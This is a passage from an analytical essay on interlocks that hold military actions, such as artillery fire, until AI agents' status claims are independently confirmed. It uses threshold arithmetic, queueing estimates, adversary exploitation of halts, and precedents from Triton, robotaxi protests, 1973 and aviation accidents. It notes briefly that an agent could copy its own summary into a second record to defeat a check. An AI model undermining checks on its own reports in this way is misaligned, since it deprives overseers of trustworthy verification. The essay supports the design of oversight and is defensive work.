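|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37% | 37 | 20 | Hold |
| Jamming, false claims unchanged | 11% | 11 | 20 | Proceed |
| Jamming, false claims double | 20% | 20 | 20 | Either |
| Jamming, false claims quadruple | 36% | 36 | 20 | Hold |

So under jamming the right choice depends on how much more often agents make false claims when links fail.

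The same figures can be used to work out how long a delay is worth accepting. If six minutes of delay cost 20 and each minute costs the same, a minute costs about 3.3. The staff should then accept a delay of up to 11 minutes when 37% of such claims are false, but only about three minutes when 11% are. Time already lost doesn't count, so nine minutes into a ten-minute check, it is probably worth waiting one more minute. But the officer may not know how long the check will take, and nine minutes of silence could mean that nobody will answer.

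### What the threshold leaves out

The formula leaves out any delay after the check. If the call reveals that the crews never heard of the closure, firing still has to wait while someone clears the airspace. If that wait does another 30 units of harm, holding does 20 units of harm when the claim is true and 50 when it is false, and the threshold rises to 20 / (100 − 30), or about 29%.

Checks can also be wrong. A radio operator at the helicopter unit might answer "all clear" without asking the crews. If the check catches 80% of false claims, it prevents only 80 of the 100 units of loss, so the threshold is 25%. If it catches half, the threshold rises to 40%, and the guns should fire on schedule even in normal conditions.

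The commander may have options besides waiting and firing. If mortars could silence the battery without sending shells through the block, at a loss of 10 in time and ammunition, using them would be better than holding the guns, and better than firing the guns whenever p is above 10%. She could also abandon the mission, which sometimes does little harm but sometimes leaves the infantry to be overrun.

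Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so nobody has to put an exact figure on either. But the ratio can be hard to agree on. An officer who thinks hitting a helicopter would be five times as bad as the delay gets a threshold of 20%, while one who thinks it would be twice as bad gets 50%. At a probability of 37%, they would give opposite orders. Agreement is harder still when the losses are of different kinds, such as the lives of a helicopter crew and control of a hill.

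The result also depends on whose losses the staff count. Suppose they count only the wasted missile, at 5, as the loss from hitting the wrong building. The threshold is then 20 / 5, or 400%, so the rule would never hold the strike, however likely the building was to be a school. Adding civilian deaths to L corrects the arithmetic, but the law still requires feasible precautions whether or not a calculation favors them.

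### How false halts add up

Suppose an operation has ten steps, each of which depends on a status claim. All ten claims are true, but the software finds no record for 8% of true claims and holds the next step each time. If the halts are independent, the chance of at least one needless hold is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

One broken link may cause several holds at once. In the extreme case, 8% of operations would meet a hold at every step and the rest would meet none. The average would still be 0.8 needless holds per operation, but a staff would probably find clustered holds easier to deal with than scattered ones, since fixing one link would clear all ten.

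The chance of a false claim also grows with the number of steps. If 5% of claims are false, about 40% of ten-step operations contain at least one, and without a check, staff would act on it. A check that catches 90% of false claims would reduce the share of operations in which one gets through to about 5%. Checking therefore causes more needless holds in longer operations, but it also stops more false claims.

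Many of these holds would not make the operation finish late. Suppose the whole operation has 30 minutes of slack and each hold takes ten minutes to clear. It finishes late only if it has four or more holds, which happens in fewer than 1% of operations when the false-halt rate is 8%. Under jamming, when 40% of true claims have no record, almost every operation has at least one hold and about 62% finish late. A staff that tested its interlock only in good conditions could easily conclude that the delays were harmless.

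### The review load

These figures assume that someone is free to clear each hold at once. If agents make 1,000 claims a day and each unreconciled claim takes ten minutes to check, the work comes to

normal: 121 × 10 minutes ≈ 20 staff hours
jamming: 425 × 10 minutes ≈ 71 staff hours.

Advisory flags create the same workload as blocking checks if staff investigate every one. But staff can save time by ignoring some flags, and the evidence in the previous section suggests that they would.

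With one officer on duty around the clock, twenty hours of work a day would keep her busy 84% of the time. If flags arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 26 minutes before she can start on one. A ten-minute check would then finish 36 minutes after the flag, on average, but the guns have only four minutes of slack. A second officer would cut the average wait to about a minute. Under jamming, two officers would fall further behind every hour, and the headquarters would need four to keep the wait to a few minutes. Battles also produce flags in bursts, so the real waits would be longer.

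Checking uses up some of the time that agents save. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes this as something of a paradox of new tools, and warns that a fast tempo tempts people to skip the checks, after which errors can compound. The agent that writes spot reports cut a 20-minute job to 90 seconds, a saving of 18.5 minutes. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the average over all claims is 1.2 minutes per claim in normal conditions and 4.3 under jamming. At that rate, a headquarters could check every flag and still save most of the time, provided it kept some of the people the agent had freed.

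That margin disappears when the software produces decisions much faster than people can review them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US intelligence officials want to use Maven for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Reviewing each decision for ten minutes would require 167 people working continuously. Six people could keep up if they spent 20 seconds on each, roughly the time Israeli reviewers reportedly spent on each person the Lavender system flagged in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

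Commanders who find a procedure too slow look for ways around it. RUSI cites a Russian military journal's account of an officer who bypassed the artillery commander and sent his requests directly to the batteries. Another Russian commander reportedly formed mortar teams from ordinary infantry, which gave him fire support that needed no further clearance.

### Does speed decide battles?

One objection to these checks is that the faster side wins, but the Pentagon statements that seem to support it are about how fast the department adopts AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," as ExecutiveGov reported. In its January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the memo's targets is to deploy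 new models within 30 days of their public release, which has no bearing on whether to hold fire for six minutes.

Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to prove decisive in war. The Pentagon is spending billions of dollars on networks and AI meant to speed up commanders' decisions, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon wants decision advantage. Is that enough?* (2026). The article also points out that future battles are likely to involve disrupted networks and too much information. Neither Annett's prediction nor the Pentagon's spending is evidence that faster decisions lead to victory.

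In the Iran campaign, the most prominent recent example, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes this as a reported tenfold increase over what the military could process before Maven. About 57 hours into the war, Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the strikes had established local air superiority. Hitting so many targets at once probably made it harder for Iran to respond, and a slower start might have led to more American deaths.

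However, a rate of 1,000 targets a day doesn't show how long the work on each target took. A car factory can finish a car every minute even though each car spends a day on the line. Similarly, a headquarters could spend an hour checking each target and still strike 1,000 in a day, if it had enough people and they started early enough.

The checks could have started early in this case. In Iran Watch's transcript of the March 2 Pentagon press briefing (2026), Caine described the operation as the result of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning. Even the president's final order came nine hours and 37 minutes before the first strikes. Ten-minute checks on 1,000 targets take 167 staff hours, so 18 people could have finished them between the order and the strikes. At an hour per target, it would have taken about 100 people. Secrecy might have made it hard to involve so many, since Caine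 said the operation was highly classified to preserve surprise.

Caine also said that the attack was timed to a "trigger event" conducted by Israeli forces, so postponing the whole operation could have had serious consequences. But commanders can drop a single building with an old record, such as the school at Minab, from the first wave without delaying the other strikes. The pace also soon slowed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 11,000 targets in 29 days, which leaves an average of about 360 a day after the first day.

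A count of targets also doesn't show how many were correct. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody can say what share of Maven's identifications during the campaign were right. In the latest public test, from 2024, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may well have improved since then, but without a record of its accuracy, nobody can tell from the campaign whether more time for checking would have made the campaign more or less effective.

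### What a few minutes are worth

The value of speed is much clearer when artillery targets other artillery. RUSI reports that Russian targeting takes three minutes when the system works and 30 otherwise. Three minutes is close to the physical limit, because a shell fired at a target 25 km away is in the air for 75 seconds. According to an analysis by Watling and Reynolds, cited by 19FortyFive, 30 minutes is enough for even truck-towed Ukrainian guns to get away, but Russian guns guided by a drone can fire back in three to five minutes, and only Ukraine's most modern mobile artillery moves fast enough to escape.

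A six-minute hold would therefore hurt a fast headquarters most. It could let nearly every target escape if added to a three-minute cycle, but it would make little difference to a 30-minute cycle because most of the targets would already have gone.

Faster and more accurate fire doesn't necessarily win campaigns. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) found that Russian targeting was inconsistent in the first months of the invasion. One Ukrainian battery came under fire while it was still setting up, but other soldiers remembered gaps of almost three hours between detection and shelling. Even so, by June 2022 Russian artillery was killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day, largely because it fired so many shells. Russia has since become much better at precision strikes but is struggling to turn them into decisive breakthroughs. CSIS's *Operational Fires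 in the Age of Punishment* found no significant link between Russian missile strikes and heavier fighting three days later. These findings concern accuracy and volume as well as speed, so they are only weak evidence about how much a delay of a few minutes matters.

The best measurements come from medical evacuation. In 2009 the US military halved its time limit for getting critically wounded troops to a hospital, from 120 minutes to 60. NEJM Clinician describes a before-and-after study of 21,089 US casualties in Afghanistan, which found lower death rates after the change. HealthDay's *U.S. Combat Deaths Declined Under 'Golden Hour Policy'* reports that the median helicopter transport time fell from 90 minutes to 43, and that the study linked faster transport to nearly 360 lives saved.

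Part of that time came from removing approvals. Kotwal, one of the researchers, explains in Vital Record's *New research shows golden hour trauma care saves lives on the battlefield* that ordering a helicopter had involved several levels of command, and that leaders simplified the procedure. This is evidence that well-meant checks can cause deaths. But battlefield medicine improved over the same years, so it is hard to say how many lives speed saved. *Reexamination of a Battlefield Trauma Golden Hour Policy* later analyzed 4,542 of the casualties to test competing explanations for the fall in deaths.

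The benefit of speed also seems to depend on the injury. *Impact of prehospital medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) transport time on combat mortality* (Maddry, Perez and colleagues, 2018) covers 669 seriously injured US troops, with a median transport time of 36 minutes. Survival fell with longer transport only among the 72 who had both lost a limb and suffered a torso injury that can bleed where nobody can press on the wound. Even for them the evidence is thin, because the 16.7% death rate when transport took over an hour was one death among six patients. There was no such trend for the other 597, possibly because tourniquets now stop most bleeding from limbs. Nearly all the journeys were short, so the result doesn't show that those patients could have waited for hours.

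Suppose an agent reports that troops have secured a landing site for an evacuation helicopter, but no record confirms it. The risk to the helicopter is the same whatever injury the waiting soldier has. A ten-minute hold could kill a soldier who is bleeding inside the chest, while a soldier who has lost a foot but has a tourniquet on would probably survive it.

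## How an adversary can exploit halts

Accidental false halts fall on missions roughly at random, but an enemy can cause them on purpose and choose the moment. Suppose a six-minute delay does 10 units of harm in nine fire missions out of ten, and 110 in the tenth, when the infantry is about to be overrun. The average is 20, which is the figure used in the threshold calculation for the harm from waiting. An enemy that knows which mission is the tenth, perhaps because its own troops are making the attack, can choose to interfere only with that one and do 110 units of harm. A headquarters that measures the harm from its interlock in exercises will therefore underestimate the harm in war, unless someone in the exercise plays the enemy.

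### What the enemy gains under each rule

Under a blocking rule, the enemy can stop the guns without going near them, just by keeping the helicopter unit's acknowledgement out of the message log or getting a contradictory entry into it. Jamming may be enough to keep the acknowledgement out. Adding a contradictory entry usually requires access to the log itself, which is harder to get, but staff would probably take longer to resolve a contradiction than a missing entry.

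Under an advisory rule, the same interference doesn't stop any action at first. It puts flags on true claims until the staff develop warning fatigue and stop investigating the flags. The enemy benefits only later, when a claim is false and nobody reads its flag. This takes patience, and the enemy can't easily tell from outside whether it is working, whereas with a block they can see whether the guns fire.

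A third possible rule holds the action for a set time, say three minutes, and then releases it. The timer limits the delay, but an enemy that can interfere for three minutes can both delay the action and make it go ahead unchecked. If the mission is instead cancelled when time runs out, as Oktenli's design would do when an authorization is missing, the same interference cancels the mission.

A rule can also allow weaker evidence when links are bad, for example by treating a closure order as acknowledged once it is logged as sent. This keeps the headquarters working under jamming, but it also lets the enemy weaken the check by jamming.

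| Rule | What the enemy has to do | What the enemy gains |
|---|---|---|
| Block until confirmed | Keep the record away, or make records disagree | The action stops for as long as the interference lasts |
| Advisory flag | Cause many flags on true claims | Staff stop checking, and a later false claim gets through |
| Release on timeout | Interfere until the time runs out | A delay, then an unchecked action |
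| Weaker evidence accepted under jamming | Jam, or imitate the signs of jamming | A weaker check, possibly when more claims are false |

A delay always helps the enemy, whereas a shot fired on an unconfirmed claim helps the enemy only if the claim is false. Which rule the enemy can exploit more therefore depends on what its jamming does. In the earlier example, holding fire causes a loss of 20. If jamming only hides records, firing causes an average loss of 11, so the enemy does better against a rule that blocks fire. If jamming also quadruples the rate of false claims, the average loss from firing rises to 36, and the enemy does better against a rule that lets the guns fire.

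If a staff had to commit to one rule and assumed the enemy would learn it, they would compare the worst cases. At these figures, the worst case is 20 for the block and 36 for letting the guns fire, so the block is safer. Letting the guns fire becomes safer if the harm from a hold exceeds 36, as it easily could if the enemy chooses when the hold happens.

Hostile input can also stall the safety checks on AI agents. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that capping a check's time doesn't solve this problem, because a check that runs out of time must either fail open, allowing the action unchecked, or fail closed, blocking it.

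There seems to be no public case of an enemy exploiting a halt triggered by an AI agent's unverified report. The nearest evidence comes from a refinery, a fleet of robotaxis and a war in 1973.

### The Triton intrusion

Many refineries have safety controllers that shut the plant down if they detect dangerous conditions. In 2017, intruders moved through the networks of a Middle Eastern plant and installed malware called Triton on its safety controllers. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the intruders used Triton in June and August. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state.

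FireEye, a security firm quoted in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, found that the controllers shut the plant down when program code failed a validation check between redundant processors. This resembles a fail-closed gate that holds an action because two records disagree.

The intruders don't seem to have wanted a shutdown. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, an indictment alleges that they designed the malware to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tested that allegation, but FireEye also judged, with moderate confidence, that the attacker had shut the plant down inadvertently. The halt worked as a defence, but with some luck, because better-written malware might not have set off the check.

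This is good evidence for failing closed. If the controllers had carried on despite the mismatch, the refinery would have kept running while the intruders controlled its safety system. It also shows that an enemy may want a check to pass when it should fail. In a headquarters, an enemy could do this by forging an acknowledgement from the helicopter unit. The interlock would accept the forged record and release the guns, and the staff would be more confident than if they had no interlock.

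But even at the refinery, which had a safe state, the halt stopped operations for several days, according to the joint advisory by US agencies, CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*. Intruders who only wanted to stop production would have succeeded even with malware that didn't work. If the guns had stopped for several days, the enemy battery could have shelled the infantry freely.

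The first shutdown also did not expose the intruders. CyberTAP, a cybersecurity program at Purdue University, reports that the plant called in investigators only after the second shutdown. Presumably the staff had taken the first for an ordinary fault. The FBI says that after the August attack the intruders got back into a file server to collect information on how the plant had responded. An enemy that triggers a hold, even by mistake, can learn how long the staff take to clear it and what they check first.

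### Robotaxis and traffic cones

In San Francisco in 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigns against cars and for cycling, walking and public transit, put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless Cruise and Waymo cars. The group wanted to halt the cars to protest the use of the city as a testing ground, according to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023).

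A cone set off the car's safety system, and the car then stayed where it was until a technician came to reset it. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the activists stopped dozens of cars this way in two weeks. Neither company told KQED, a local public broadcaster, why a cone had this effect. Even without an explanation, the activists could easily trigger a halt that was hard to end, and they could do so as often as they liked.

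The more effort an override takes, the more an enemy gains by causing a hold. If the fires officer can release the guns after one radio call, the enemy gains a minute or two. If she needs a signature from a senior officer who is asleep or in a helicopter, the enemy gains much more time. But the effort required also stopped doctors in Cleveland from overriding blocks carelessly.

The protest probably did little damage to the companies' operations. Mission Local (2023) followed four activists who met at about 9:30 one Saturday evening in July and reached their third and last car at 10:40. KQED reported in August that Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at any time and that Cruise had run 300 at night until regulators made it halve its fleet after a crash. Three cars out of about 400 is less than 1%. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet. It had an obvious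 interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with these figures. The protest also failed to achieve its political aim, since the state regulator voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

A headquarters could be much more vulnerable than the robotaxis were. The activists had to find each car and walk up to it, but an enemy that cuts off one message log could stop every action whose gate reads that log. Where halts occur matters as well as how many there are. Safe Street Rebel posted that two stalled Cruise cars at opposite ends of a block had hemmed in other drivers. Similarly, a hold on one airspace closure could keep a whole flight of helicopters on the ground.

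### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

Egypt and Syria took Israel almost completely by surprise when they attacked on October 6, 1973, although Israel had watched their armies gather for days. Historians often attribute the surprise to earlier alarms. According to Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, Egypt's deception plan was meant to force the Israeli military onto alert periodically until it got used to such maneuvers.

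Israel's main precaution was to call up reservists. A call-up is an action rather than a delay, but like a hold, it is a burdensome response to an uncertain warning. The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, says Israel could mobilize 200,000 reservists from a Jewish population of just over 3 million, and that keeping them in the field for long would have wrecked the economy. Egypt could stage another exercise at far lower cost.

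On the usual account, this worked. Makovsky (2023) writes in *Miscalculations and Legacies* that Israel had mobilized its reserves a few times before for what turned out to be false alarms, and that this time it did not act. A historian writes in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had "cried wolf" many times in the previous two years. Analysts could reasonably take the maneuvers of autumn 1973 for the same drills as in earlier years. If Ahram Online is right about the plan, Egypt provoked alerts so that Israel would stop responding to them.

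However, the best-known false alarm, Israel's call-up of some reservists in May 1973, may not have been a response to a feared attack. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), which draws on the minutes of government and general staff meetings, argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring and that the call-up was for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the call-up was not a costly mistake from which Israel could have learned the wrong lesson.

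Israel's inaction in October also has other explanations. Makovsky quotes Mordechai Gazit, a former aide to Prime Minister Golda Meir, who thought that Israel's leaders trusted the standing army to hold without the reserves. The head of military intelligence was convinced that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had a much stronger air force, so he would probably have dismissed the signs even without the earlier alarms. The claim that Egypt planned all this comes from the side that benefited from the surprise, and it may make the planning look neater than it was.

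An alarm can also be right even if nothing happens afterwards. In November 1972, Israeli intelligence received reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. The head of military intelligence told Meir that the chance of an attempt to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". No attack came, but Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records later news that Sadat had backed away from his plan for the moment. Judged by the outcome, the warning would have counted as false, although the plan seems to have been real. A fires officer can make the same mistake. If the helicopter crews never received the closure order but happened to be on the ground, she may remember the flag as a nuisance even though it was right.

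The 1973 case is therefore weak evidence that repeated alarms wear people down, and the experiments on false alarms support that claim better. The case more strongly suggests that a capable enemy can hide real preparations among movements its opponent has learned to expect. The enemy could do this on a smaller scale by jamming the same helicopter unit every morning for two weeks before the attack.

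### Replies and their costs

A sudden rise in unreconciled claims can be a warning of attack. In the earlier example, a headquarters has about five an hour in normal conditions and almost 18 under jamming. If claims arrive at random, an alarm set to go off at 12 claims in an hour would give a false alarm about once a week, but it would detect that level of jamming within the first hour about 94% of the time. The refinery could have used a cruder version of this rule and investigated any unexplained shutdown.

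The alarm takes some of the investigators' time, and more than the calculation suggests, because a busy battle also produces gaps in bursts. It can't detect an enemy that suppresses only the one acknowledgement that matters, or that increases its interference slowly over several weeks. It also doesn't show whether a particular claim is true, so it should prompt staff to look for other evidence. If it automatically relaxed the rule, the enemy could set it off to get the rule relaxed.

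Another reply is to confine each hold to the step that depends on the claim. The guns can then still fire on targets that don't require shooting through the closed block of airspace. An enemy has to interfere with many records to stop many actions, just as the activists had to put a cone on each car. But someone has to work out in advance which actions depend on which claims and update the list as the plan changes, and any dependency they miss leaves an action unprotected. Confining the hold also doesn't help the infantry under fire, because the step on hold is the one they need.

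Independent routes do help with that step. An acknowledgement might reach the headquarters through the message system or by voice over a different radio network, and either could count. Suppose jamming leaves 40% of true claims without a record on each route, and the failures are independent. The share of true claims on hold is then

either record is enough: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%
both records are required: 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%.

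Accepting either record makes halts much harder to induce, but it gives the enemy two records it could forge. If it could forge each one 2% of the time, a false claim would pass the check about 4% of the time when either record is enough, and 0.04% when both are required. A staff more worried about an attack like Triton than about one like the traffic cones might reasonably require both.

A second route requires radios, frequencies and operators, and it may be less independent than it looks. If both networks use the same satellite or relay, one attack can cut both, and 40% of true claims remain on hold. An agent can also undermine the check by copying its own summary into the second system, so that one false claim appears in both.

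If all links are lost, additional routes don't help because they are lost too. The software can still confine its holds, but it can't release the waiting step. The alarm for a rise in unreconciled claims only confirms an outage that everyone at the headquarters can already see.

Confirmation may still work if the people carrying out the action can do it where they are. A battery with its own small radar, or an observer with a clear view, could check the block of sky before firing. The FBI followed a similar principle after Triton when it recommended putting safety systems on isolated networks, sending data out only through one-way gateways, and controlling and auditing the physical keys that put a controller into programming mode, since a remote intruder can't turn them.

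Local confirmation is expensive because every battery needs its own equipment and trained people. An active radar may also give away the battery's position. If the controller is isolated, someone has to go to it to change anything. People can confirm only what they can observe from where they stand. They may miss a helicopter flying behind a ridge or in cloud, and nobody at the guns can tell whether a building 20 km away is a clinic. If every link is down in such cases, the commander on the spot has to decide without confirmation, whether the software blocks or warns.

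## Precedents from aviation

Aircraft have carried automatic interlocks and warnings for decades, and investigators have described many of their failures in detail. The cases below are good evidence of when people can safely let a machine stop an action. They don't show how often AI agents are wrong, because the devices relied on switches and sensors rather than an agent's report, and no enemy was trying to trigger them.

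### Thrust reversers in Bangkok and Warsaw

A thrust reverser turns an engine's exhaust forward to slow an aircraft on the runway. On May 26, 1991, the left reverser of Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767, opened without a command as the aircraft climbed out of Bangkok. *Boeing 767-300ER*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that the exhaust disrupted the airflow over the wing. The crew lost control, the aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died.

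Valves were supposed to keep hydraulic power from reaching the thrust reverser in flight. In a 1991 letter, the NTSB, the US accident investigator, warned that a fault in one valve could open the reverser once another valve had opened. Nobody established what had failed in the accident, according to SKYbrary's *B763, en-route, North West Thailand, 1991*. A warning would hardly have helped, because the pilots needed to apply full aileron and rudder within four to six seconds to keep control, and their training had not covered this.

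Before the accident, in-flight thrust reverser deployment had been tested only at low airspeed and idle thrust, not at the higher speed and thrust of a climb, according to a newspaper report cited in the University of Bielefeld's *The Lauda Air B767 Accident*. An FAA task force later set a standard for existing aircraft types. A type met it if the aircraft was controllable after an accidental deployment, or if a catastrophic deployment was "extremely improbable". A manufacturer could therefore reduce either L, the harm in the earlier threshold, or p, its probability.

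Two years after Bangkok, a lock meant to prevent such accidents contributed to another one. On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Its reversers could open only when weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears. The ground spoilers, wing panels that remove lift, could deploy only under the same condition or when wheel speed exceeded 72 knots on both sides. According to the official report (University of Bielefeld transcription, 1996), the crew could not override the lock.

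The pilots had banked slightly to the right against a crosswind, and the right gear touched the runway nine seconds before the left gear's recorded touchdown. The aircraft used 755 m of runway in that time. It ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one pilot and one passenger died.

The shock absorber sensors seem to have worked correctly. The left one wasn't compressed because the aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight. Spoilers would have removed that lift and pressed the wheels onto the runway, but the software wouldn't deploy them until the wheels were already pressed down. An interlock on artillery could create the same trap if the guns' target were the jammer keeping the helicopter unit's acknowledgement out of the log. The interlock would prevent the guns from firing on the jammer until the jamming had stopped.

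It is uncertain how much an override would have helped. The crew selected full reverse thrust four seconds after the first touch, about 1,110 m along the 2,800 m runway, when the aircraft was moving at 84.4 m/s. At the average deceleration recorded in the rollout, about 2.1 m/s², it would have needed

84.4² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,700 m

to stop, which is roughly the runway that remained. That assumes the wheels would have gripped as well with less weight on them. The official report names the crew's decisions as the cause and the design as something that limited their braking. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The report is inconsistent about whether the lock also delayed the wheel brakes, which began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down.

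The Bangkok and Warsaw accidents show the two ways a gate can fail. In the Bangkok accident, a thrust reverser opened when it should have stayed shut, and in the Warsaw accident, one stayed shut when the crew needed it. Engineers could have shortened the delay at Warsaw by requiring only one compressed shock absorber instead of two, but reversers could then also open when an aircraft touches down on one side, bounces and climbs away.

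An interlock can block the action that would make an aircraft safe. In Copenhagen in April 2022, an A320 bounced several times on landing, the reversers opened, and the captain decided to take off again. AIB Denmark's *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022* (2024) explains that the engine software didn't let a reverser close without weight on the wheels. The left gear was in the air, so the left reverser stayed open, and the crew briefly lost full control before they recovered and landed on one engine. Airbus has since developed additional safeguards. A blocking check on weapons should likewise be able to hold an order to fire, but never an order to cease fire.

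### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS is flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushes the nose down when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. It originally used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people.

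The FAA responded to the first crash with a procedure for pilots, according to its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020). On the flight just before that crash, the crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same, and on November 7, 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised checklist. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA then required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure. A headquarters could make the same mistake if it judged its advisory flags by one officer who had handled a flag well.

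The redesigned software compares the readings of the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and lights a warning that requires no action from the crew. In this example of reconciliation with a block, one sensor's reading corresponds to the status claim, the other's to the independent record, and the nose-down command to the downstream action. Boeing based the 5.5 degrees on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A headquarters could similarly set a time limit for acknowledgements by measuring how long genuine ones usually take.

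The software treats a missing reading differently from a contradictory one. If one sensor's circuit fails and the computer receives no valid reading from it, MCAS uses the other sensor. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because even then MCAS could give only one limited command. The first reason wouldn't hold for a headquarters under jamming, because the same interference can both remove the record and make the claim false.

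Pilots can fly safely without MCAS. Its main purpose is to make the control column feel heavier in maneuvers outside normal flight, as the certification rules require. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's stall behavior with MCAS on and off, and it met the requirements both ways. So the harm from waiting, W, is close to zero, while the harm from acting on a false reading could be hundreds of deaths. Under the earlier formula, the software should block MCAS even if the disputed reading is very probably right.

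The block also stops only the software. The pilots keep control of the aircraft and can override MCAS with switches even when it is working. An interlock on the guns, however, stops the commander. A closer equivalent to the MCAS redesign would be a rule that prevents an agent from issuing further orders based on its own unreconciled claim but still lets officers issue them. A false halt would do much less harm under this rule than under a hold on the guns, because it would only return the work to a person, though staff would still need time to do it.

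Boeing may have had a commercial reason for initially leaving out the comparison. Satcom Guru's *regulations around augmentation systems* (2019) quotes a Seattle Times interview with Rick Ludtke, a former Boeing engineer. He thought a two-sensor version with an automatic shut-off would have required a new cockpit alert, and said managers wanted to avoid any change big enough to require simulator training. An existing sensor-disagreement alert also didn't work on aircraft whose airline had not chosen an optional gauge.

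### Take-off warnings that stayed silent

Flaps and slats are wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. If pilots start a take-off without setting them correctly, a warning should sound. The warning is advisory, since the pilots can continue.

On August 20, 2008, the crew of Spanair Flight 5022, an MD-82, tried to take off from Madrid without extending the flaps or slats. According to the official findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they had skipped the flaps on two checklists, and their last visual check was not a real check of the flaps' position. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the warning system did not flag the error and that 154 of the 172 people on board died.

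CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011), from Spain's accident investigators, describes a possible reason the take-off warning did not sound. A relay called R2-5 switched several systems between ground and flight modes. On the ground, it enabled the warning and turned off the heater of an outside temperature probe. In the three days before the crash, the flight recorder captured six occasions when the probe was far too hot on the ground, and crews logged three of them. A relay stuck in the flight position would explain both the hot probe and the silent warning. But the Aviation Safety Network notes that investigators could not reliably establish why the warning failed.

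Shortly before the accident, technicians pulled the circuit breaker for the probe's heater, which stopped the probe from heating but left the relay unrepaired. They then cleared the aircraft to fly. The maintenance manual had instructions for a heater that failed in flight, but not for one that ran on the ground.

The pulled breaker may also have hidden another clue to the position of the flaps. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, cannot enter take-off mode while the flap lever is in the retracted position. This is a weak interlock, because pilots can bypass it by moving the throttles by hand. But the same breaker powered the panel on which pilots select take-off mode. With the breaker pulled, the autothrottle should have failed to enter that mode whatever the position of the flaps, so the failure would have had an explanation unrelated to them. An officer who knows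 that a log is faulty could similarly dismiss a missing acknowledgement as a result of the fault.

The warning had failed on similar aircraft before. In 2007 an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted, and the alarm did not sound because a tripped circuit breaker had put the aircraft's systems in flight mode. CIAIAC reports that the crew had trouble finding the breaker because frequent use had turned its white marking grey. The Madrid report also lists the 1987 crash of Northwest Airlines Flight 255, an MD-82 that took off from Detroit in the wrong configuration. A post on a pilots' forum, *Spanair accident at Madrid*, attributes the alarm's failure in Detroit to a loss of electrical power.

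A working alarm that has found nothing wrong is as silent as a broken one. Reconciliation software has the same weakness if it displays only problems. If it crashes, it stops raising flags, and the fires officer sees the same clean screen as when every unit has acknowledged. The screen should instead show positive results, such as the time of each acknowledgement in the log, and when the check last ran. This gives her more to read, but a blank screen no longer suggests that all is well.

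Replacing the alarm with an interlock might not have prevented these take-offs. An interlock that withheld take-off thrust until the flaps were set would have to switch off in flight, when pilots need full thrust with the flaps retracted. If it relied on the same relay as the alarm, it too would be disabled when the relay stuck in the flight position. A relay stuck in the ground position could be worse, because the interlock might then cut thrust in the air.

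### The F-16's ground-collision system

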